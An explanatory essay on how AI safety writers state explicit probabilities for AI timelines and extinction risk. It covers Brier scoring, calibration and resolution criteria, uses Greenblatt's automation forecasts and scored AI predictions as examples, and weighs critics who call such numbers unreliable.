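# Stating explicit probabilities in AI safety research and strategy writing

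## What a stated probability says, and how AI safety writers use it

AI safety writers often state how likely they think something is as a number. A newspaper columnist might call an outcome "possible" or "a real risk", but an author on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's writing appears, would probably give it a figure such as 30%, usually with a date. Writers give probabilities for when AI will reach some level of capability (an AI timeline), what a given policy would change, and whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (the speaker's "p(doom)"). Supporters value numbers because others can check them later. Critics answer that a number implies more knowledge than anyone has, or that it misleads readers.

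A typical example is Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026. In it, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety organisation's chief scientist, raised his estimate of the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to "a bit below 30%". He did so mostly because AI systems were finishing software engineering ("SWE") projects that would take people months or years, so long as a machine could easily check the result. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that further thought might well shift them.

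His figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. It isn't a frequency, since there will only be one 2028, and it isn't a measurement of anything inside an AI system. Two people with different information can hold different credences about the same event without either having made a mistake. But someone with a credence of 30% should regard a bet on the event that risks 3 dollars to win 7 as fair, and should be only mildly surprised if the event happens.

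### Scoring 15% against 30%

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the April figure as exactly 30%. The usual measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
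|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Moving from 15% to 30% therefore saves Greenblatt about 0.23 if full automation arrives in time and costs him about 0.07 if it doesn't. Whether he should want that trade depends on what he believes. If his credence is p and he writes down q, the score he should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. With a credence of 30%, he expects 0.21 from writing 30% and roughly 0.23 from writing 15%. So a forecaster who cares about the score does best by writing down what he actually thinks, with no shading towards caution or drama.

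A single outcome reveals very little about whether a forecaster is any good. If the event happens, that favours someone who said 30% over someone who said 15% by only two to one (0.30 against 0.15). If it doesn't, that favours the 15% forecaster by about 1.2 to one (0.85 against 0.70). People want to test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the claims they give 30% come true. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and testing it takes a fairly large one. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of ten claims, there is more than a one-in-three chance that two or fewer come true. Out of a hundred such claims, usually between 21 and 39 come true, so a count of only 15 would be strong evidence of poor calibration.

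That assumes the hundred claims are independent. Forecasts about AI mostly aren't, because one year of fast progress pushes many of them in the same direction.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, faced the single-outcome problem in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%. A 4% event should happen about once in 25 tries, so the miss doesn't by itself show that the model was wrong. They looked for flaws in the model anyway, which seems right, because the outcome would favor a rival model that had given 40% over theirs by at least ten to one.

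The size of Greenblatt's revision is informative too. In odds, 15% is 15 to 85 and 30% is 30 to 70, so the odds rose by a factor of about 2.4. By Bayes' rule, that factor is how much more he would have expected the new evidence in a world where full automation arrives by the end of 2028 than in a world where it doesn't. A reader can borrow the factor without borrowing the starting point. Someone who began at 5% and accepted his reading of the evidence would end up at about 11%. (Some of the shift may be second thoughts about old evidence, which the factor can't separate out.)

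The rounding affects this comparison, though, because in a footnote Greenblatt gives 30% to a slightly weaker event, which he calls AI R&D parity, and "perhaps 26%" to full automation. The earlier 15% was for full automation, so the comparable change is from 15% to 26%, which raises the odds by a factor of 2.0.

### What surrounds the number

The 26% and 30% forecasts differ because they use different resolution criteria, the conditions fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Greenblatt counts parity as reached when the leading AI company would be better off firing all the humans who work on AI research and development than going back to the AI of 2020. "Humans" here means everyone who can program or has done machine learning research. Full automation is a stricter condition, met when firing them all would slow the work by only about 5%.

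These definitions are much more precise than "AI takes over AI research", but both describe a hypothetical, and no company will fire its whole research staff to settle a forecast. The AI Futures Project uses a similar test for its "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) asked how anyone would know when that point had been reached. Greenblatt had faced a similar problem in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), where he tried to make a loose prediction by the AI company Anthropic definite enough to judge. He thought part of it would be relatively easy to judge, at least for people working at AI companies. Other kinds of automation would be harder to assess, and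 outsiders might have to wait if a company didn't release its strongest systems.

He was right to worry about the outsiders. A year later, the evaluation group METR got deep access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Even with access to that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to interpret it.

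A difference in criteria can look like a difference in belief. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could do research and development entirely on its own by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. That is more than double Greenblatt's figure for the same date. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, but nobody can say how much without knowing whether Clark would accept the 5% test. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates six things people mean when they quote a timeline, ranging from a system with particular capabilities existing to everyone dying. His own figure for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is under 50%, "but not so far under".

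Forecasts can also leave out some possibilities. In his April numbers, Greenblatt includes ordinary regulatory obstacles but "mostly? probably?" ignores aggressive government action to slow AI down, which he says may be a mistake. His numbers are therefore close to conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing assuming that another holds. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast similarly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of one strong enough to rule the event out would lower 26% to roughly 21%.

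Conditional forecasts are also useful because they show which facts would change the author's mind. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview, Greenblatt doubted that AI help was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that if it were, his median date for AI R&D parity, by which he thinks parity is as likely as not to have happened, would move from five years away to about two and a half.

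The last caveat is that a stated probability may not be stable. Greenblatt says in the April post that he had moved a moderate amount towards longer timelines within the previous week, just from thinking about it. He explains in a footnote that he still writes 26% rather than "about a quarter" because he would expect to forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. He adds that this can be true even though he will probably revise the figure a good deal.

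### Greenblatt's estimates from 2025 to 2026

The April figure is one point in a series, and the series went down before it went up.

| When | Event | Near date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI able to largely automate AI R&D, whether or not anyone deploys it | 25% within four years | 50% within eight years |
| August 2025 | AI capable of fully automating AI R&D | 15% by the start of 2029 | 45% by the start of 2033 |
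| April 2026 | Full automation | 26% by the end of 2028 | – |
| April 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by the end of 2028 | 50% by early 2031 |

He gave the first pair in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. The interviewer asked about "largely" automating AI research, or "roughly" automating a whole AI company, so the event was defined more loosely than the later ones.

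The drop came after OpenAI released GPT-5. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, but by August he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) presents part of his reasoning as a chain of conditional steps. He gave about 25% (with a question mark) to AI systems succeeding four times in five on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even given that, he thought full automation by the start of 2029 was unlikely. The probability of both steps is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If "unlikely" means anything below one half, this route accounts for less than 12.5 percentage points of his 15%. The rest presumably comes from scenarios where AI systems reach that success rate during 2028 and a breakthrough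 leads to full automation within months. He doesn't explain this remainder, and readers can notice it only because he gave numbers for two of the three quantities.

The rise in 2026 followed a run of models from Anthropic and OpenAI that beat his expectations, then beat them again after he had adjusted. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update, he put his median for full automation at about early 2031 and his 25th percentile at about mid-2028. He later said these figures didn't accurately reflect his views, which had moved towards slightly longer timelines as he thought about them more carefully.

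Later in the year, Greenblatt also estimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a private estimate from him of a 1.7-fold uplift to AI research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The two figures are probably consistent, because the first is for labour and the second is for overall progress. Greenblatt's earlier post on Mythos gave a rough formula for converting one into the other. It raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, because experiments also need computing power, and applies the result to the two-thirds of progress that comes from better algorithms. A labour speed-up of 1.7 then makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

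METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November was about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Greenblatt's expectation was at or below the bottom of METR's range. His 26% predates that evidence, so quoting it as his view at the end of 2026 would be a mistake.

### Where the habit came from

This practice rests on the Bayesian idea that probability measures belief, which is much older than AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave the forum its standard statement of the idea in a 2008 essay, *Probability is in the Mind*. He imagines a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know which way. Your probability of heads should still be one half, even though you are certain that the coin does not land heads half the time, because the one half describes your own ignorance. Yudkowsky explains what probabilities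 are in the essay and does not tell readers to publish them. But if a probability describes a person's belief, it makes sense to ask for one even about an event with no precedent, and LessWrong users got into the habit of asking.

Forecasting tournaments added scoring to the practice of stating probabilities. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical questions with fixed resolution criteria. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose team won, called the best performers superforecasters.

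LessWrong users looking for the origin of the term p(doom) found a 2010 comment by Tim Tyler, who says he started using the term in about 2009. He meant it rudely, arguing that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" should not consult an organisation that raises money by warning of doom. The users found no other uses until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion, and they could not tell whether he had coined it independently. It spread widely after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then people were using it seriously, for events that ranged from the death of everyone to a permanent loss of human control, and often without saying which they meant.

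## The case for stating numbers, and the record of scored AI forecasts

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran their office, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

The blogger Scott Alexander bases his defence of numbers on the same problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines an expert reporting on whether people will land on Mars before 2050. If she calls it "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether she means 5% or 25%, and many agencies would plan differently for each. She could say "very unlikely", but that also fits a landing on Pluto and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy. Each extra grade needs a new phrase that everyone has to learn. Percentages give her a hundred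 grades that people already know how to order.

This shows that a number conveys a credence more exactly, but not that the credence is worth having. To argue that it can be, Alexander cites Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. When they give something a 17% chance, it happens about 17% of the time, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and a trader who relied on their number would do better than one who always added five points. If someone still refuses to call that number "the chance" of the event, Alexander suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and treating it exactly like a probability.

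Alexander doesn't think a probability also has to convey how much evidence is behind it. A philosopher of religion and a teenager can both be "not sure" whether God exists, and anyone who wants to know which of them has thought about it can ask. He also doesn't see numbers as a substitute for argument. He compares quoting the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% probability of an AI catastrophe to quoting what climatologists believe about warming, because in both cases people learn what an informed person concluded and can then read the reasons.

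The weak point in this argument is that Samotsvety's 17% has those useful properties because the team forecasts well, as its results on many settled questions show. A 17% from someone without such results might have none of them.

### Comparing numbers and combining them

Stating numbers also lets people see whether they disagree. Two writers who both call AI takeover "a real risk" might put its probability at 2% and 60%. Readers can also combine someone's numbers to work out what else they imply, which they can't do with phrases like "fairly soon" and "it may take a while". A reader of Astral Codex Ten did this with Alexander's forecasts. Alexander had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, and separate odds on how long such AI would take to displace workers. The reader multiplied the two to get a 1-in-16 chance that AI would replace half of all knowledge-work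 positions by 2030, and started negotiating a bet. Alexander's numbers probably imply a higher figure, since the AI could also arrive after 2027 and spread faster.

### Whether the last digit carries information

A common worry about writing 26% instead of "about a quarter" is that the extra precision carries no information. One way to test this is to round the forecasts and score them again. The rounded forecasts should score worse on average only if the last digit carries information.

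Friedman, Baker, Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether rounding probabilities makes forecasts less accurate, using 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA geopolitical tournament. They sorted the forecasts into a few broad bands, matching verbal scales that intelligence analysts use, gave every forecast in a band the same value, and compared the Brier scores with those of the original forecasts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

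Rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes an earlier version of the test, in which Mellers found that superforecasters became less accurate even when she rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%, while ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even at the nearest 20%.

The losses are small because someone whose credence is p but who writes q should expect his Brier score to be worse by only (p − q)². Putting both of Alexander's Mars forecasts down as 15% adds 0.01 to the expected score of each. Writing 30% in place of 26% adds 0.0016, and writing 25% adds 0.0001. Greenblatt defends his 26% by saying that the precision makes his guesses "very slightly better", which is about as much as the evidence could support. Whether it supports even that depends on whether he forecasts AI as well as superforecasters forecast elections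 and wars, which can't be settled from the tournament's results.

### Practice and feedback

The defenders' last argument is that people get better at estimating probabilities when they write their estimates down and score them. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people give probabilities for 200 answers per session over 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. The participants improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

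In the IARPA tournament, a more practical test, Tetlock's team randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took under an hour. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones across the four years. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of the tournament, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites work showing that they went on performing well in later years.

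So training works, at least when forecasters get many answers quickly. A writer who puts 26% on an event by the end of 2028 will get one answer, years later. If AI safety writers want to learn from feedback, they mostly need to forecast questions that resolve within about a year.

### Greenblatt against Anthropic

Greenblatt tried to get that kind of feedback in November 2025. Anthropic had told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners across most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave this prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He couldn't tell what probability Anthropic had in mind, because "we expect" suggested more than 50% and "could" suggested something closer to 25%, so he assumed 50%. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems were still obviously unable,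 at the start of July 2027, to automate AI research, remote scientific work at a typical company, or most remote white-collar jobs.

To find out sooner who was right, he compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length and worked out what someone who expected powerful AI by March 2027 should expect before then. The last row is his own forecast.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
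|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | Engineering fully automated | All |
| December 2026 (Greenblatt) | 1.75 times | Nearly a day's work |

Speed-up in 2026 has looked much more like the upper rows than the last one. The task-length evidence points the same way but is noisier. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it completes software tasks of that length half the time. Greenblatt had suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's internal tasks. That gives six hours, most of a working day, which the fast timeline predicted for roughly that month. However, METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,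 so this is weak evidence on its own.

By November the gap was harder to dismiss. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Because computing power also limits progress, she reasoned that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two, perhaps by ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Greenblatt's own conversion formula gives around 5 if AI caused all of the doubling, and a little under 4 if it caused the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred. All of these figures are at least twice Greenblatt's 1.75, though the comparison isn't exact because they cover all research labour, not just engineering.

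Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post had already identified the main point of disagreement, which was how fast METR's time horizon was doubling. One reader argued that it was doubling every 3.45 months, much faster than the long-run rate of every seven months. Greenblatt replied that he expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months, and that the Anthropic timeline would need one of less than a month. In his April post for Redwood Research, he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. He also wrote that his earlier predictions had been wrong to expect time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as those on METR's own tasks, since they turned out to be around 20 times as long.

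Another reader checked the 6% in a different way. METR's trend had held for six years, so Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with a short history, gives about a 22% chance that it breaks within the next two. If half of the breaks are upward, the chance of any acceleration above trend is 11%, which makes 6% for an extreme one at least roughly plausible. He could make this crude check only because Greenblatt had given a number.

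The headline prediction is still open. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Anthropic's date could easily pass without powerful AI. If it does, Greenblatt's 6% will score better than the assumed 50%, by a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, but he was wrong about most of the milestones along the way. Those milestones have been more informative than the final outcome will be, which is a good reason for forecasters to write them down.

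Anthropic's Jack Clark has since put 30% on AI training its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and 60% on it by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Greenblatt reads "powerful AI" as including that ability. If so, Clark can't consistently give more than 30% to powerful AI by early 2027, which is well below the confidence that "we expect" implies.

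### The mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a similar exchange in 2021. They had been arguing at length about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt, and looked for a near-term question they disagreed on. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

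Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and OpenAI also reported a gold-level result. If the forecasts are taken as exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71, and the outcome favours Yudkowsky by two to one. That is mild evidence for his picture of AI progress, though both had thought gold unlikely. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which was the sixth that year. Neither company's system solved it, so that forecast was on the right side of 50%.

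In words, both men would have said "probably not", and 2025 would have taught nobody anything about which of them to trust.

### How AI forecasts have scored

Professional forecasters did worse on the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks. Hadshar counts 169 participants in an account she wrote with the institute, about half superforecasters and half experts. The institute checked the near-term questions in 2025, and Vox covered the results in *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), with a headline that said "They were all wrong." The institute found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across four questions on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes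 that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

Later forecasts show much the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups, including his own. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

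Some forecasts were far off. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given such a solution a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

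His count is somewhat biased towards finding forecasts too slow. Many of them run to the end of 2026 or beyond, and he scored them in October. A forecast can prove too slow before its deadline, but it usually can't be judged too fast until the deadline has passed. For example, Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may still prove too high. This bias can't explain the gap between 94% and 32%, but "almost everyone" may have been less uniform than his count suggests.

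The record is better for one-year forecasts by people who follow the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 points, on a hacking benchmark. Some respondents were helped by results that came out while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the median of the earlier FrontierMath forecasts by the end of 2024, and that people who answered after its results came out forecast much higher scores.

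Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Yet by November, the AI-driven acceleration implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario. An older analysis by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated things like computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd's results are compatible with that. He and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

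These results weaken the case for taking a good general forecaster's number on AI at face value. Alexander's argument relied on such forecasters, who did worse than specialists at predicting AI benchmarks. The results also support the claim that stating numbers makes mistakes visible and sometimes fixable. Todd traced his errors to two habits. He had split the difference between the old, slower trend and the new one, and he had wrongly treated a rise in benchmark scores from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both and his forecasts had improved. Cotra had less success correcting hers. In January 2026 she noticed that the recent trend might be faster and raised her forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year to 24 hours, but by March she already thought that was much too low.

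### Who has a track record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) argues that people in the LessWrong community talk as though they had forecasting records when they have none. Jotto999 mainly criticized Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus forecasters for moving their dates sharply after a new AI model came out, but had no record on the site himself. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". But Kokotajlo accepted most of the criticism. He thought his own AGI forecasts were better than Metaculus's, and said he didn't have much of a track record. The AGI questions wouldn't resolve for years, and he thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

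Others in the thread tried to settle the matter by rereading Yudkowsky's old debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to use a hand-built database of facts well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, an expectation that language models have refuted. Christiano thought Hanson's timelines looked crazy, but that Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny team taking over the world looked worse than it had at the time. Davis also noted that people deciding afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" can far too easily decide in their own favour.

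The complaint still mostly holds four years later. Todd reports five formal forecasts, with three results inside his intervals and two far above them. If he meant these as 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions, had resolved only five by August 2026. It marks each one as a hit or a miss, which can't measure calibration. Greenblatt's most important forecasts extend to 2028 and beyond.

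A usable record would have to be far larger. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a Metaculus contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI systems over a season of questions. The professionals' leads of 11, 18 and 20 points per question in three past seasons were statistically significant, but a lead of nearly 9 points in another wasn't, so even a full season of scored questions can be too small a sample to detect a moderate difference in skill.

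No AI safety writer has published a scored record on AI questions large enough to test calibration. Eli Lifland, who comes closest, has a long scored record in general forecasting competitions and has forecast with Samotsvety, but his most detailed public record on AI is *AI 2027*, which he and Kokotajlo graded themselves.

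## The objection that the numbers claim more than anyone knows

All the AI forecasts scored so far concern outcomes such as benchmark results or company revenue. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the probabilities people give for extinction are guesses that no government should act on.

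The two computer scientists begin by imagining that they announce an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence, and the percentage itself wouldn't count as evidence. They think people forget this when the subject is AI, because most probabilities come from some sound method. They know of only three things a forecaster can offer a sceptic: past frequencies, a model of the mechanism, or his own judgement.

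### Frequencies, mechanisms and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used for the estimate, and someone always has to choose it. For car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. In politics, the right choice is less clear. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation or, just as reasonably, as a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried reference classes including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps predict whether humans will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

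A good enough model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The nearest equivalent for AI is models that estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these models much weaker, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether anyone will lose control of the system.

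That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to show up on a graph. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

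### What a track record could show

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still point to past accuracy. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. So someone could overstate tiny risks ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

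The figure of a trillion questions assumes that F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the effect of G's small errors. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 800 are enough. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events will almost certainly see none happen, though his forecasts imply less than a 5% chance of that result. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call such errors undetectable. But detecting them takes many questions about rare events, and those events would still have to resemble AI extinction in the relevant ways.

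Critics also think scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, so anyone with only a rough range in mind has reason to report the upper part of it. Even without that incentive, a wide range can produce a high number. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01%, but thinks there's a 10% chance that it's 20%, gets the best expected score by writing 2%. That is the right number for betting, but a reader who takes it for the level of risk the forecaster thinks most likely will overestimate that level by a factor of 200.

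### A claim about governments

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts. They argue that when a state restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, it owes those people a justification, and that a forecaster's unexplained hunch doesn't provide one. They largely agree with Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events, and they think extinction forecasts may be useful to companies.

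This is easier to defend than the claim that the numbers mean nothing, but it doesn't make its proponents neutral. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a judgement about something unprecedented. One reader asked them why uncertainty shouldn't also lead governments to look for policies that help if the risk is high. In a footnote, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They also wrote that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters' and not the AI experts', but Todd found that superforecasters have since been worse at predicting AI progress.

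Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. She also saw it as a strength that estimates change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, commentators disagreed about whether it would, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. However, that question resolved within three months, and wars have many precedents.

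Hickman cares less about the overall probability of extinction than about which earlier events would change it. She imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, and who gives that attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. The error would have been much harder to catch in words, which favors using explicit probabilities, but it also supports the objection by showing how easily people write "one in a million" without working out what it implies.

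### Ranges with no best number inside them

A more philosophical objection is that although belief comes in degrees, the degree does not have to be a single number. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni raised it in comments on *AI 2027*. He argues that an intuition is only as reliable as whatever produced it, and people who forecast superintelligence get very little feedback on an unusually complicated question, so he sees no reason to expect their intuitions to be very precise. An honest belief may therefore be an interval, which should be wider when there is less precedent. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence.

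Suppose someone's credence that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 is the interval from 10% to 50%. She would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens, and she would sell one for 50 cents or more. At 30 cents she has no view on whether to buy or sell. This differs from thinking 30 cents is a fair price, because then she would buy at 29 cents, and she wouldn't.

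If a researcher responds by averaging her models, her doubt moves from the probability to the weights. Suppose she gives equal weight to a model that implies 10% and a model that implies 50%. Her credence is then 30%, but she has to explain why the weights are equal and not 60 to 40.

DiGiovanni still reasons with probabilities. Someone with this range can still think automation by 2028 is far more likely than a large asteroid strike. But nobody can score a range as they would a single number, and a range often doesn't help people decide what to do. If a policy is worth adopting at 40% but not at 15%, someone whose range is 10% to 50% can't tell whether to support it.

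The blogger Violet Hour, in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, thinks it can be too early to assign probabilities when someone doesn't yet understand what the possibilities are. A poker player who knows the deck and the rules gains by calculating what an opponent probably holds. A player who doesn't know the rules, what a deck contains, or even what a card game is could attach probabilities to the possibilities as she confusedly sees them, but she'd do much better to ask what everyone is doing. Bayesian theory describes an agent whose list of possibilities is already complete, so she can't use it to decide when to stop asking and start calculating.

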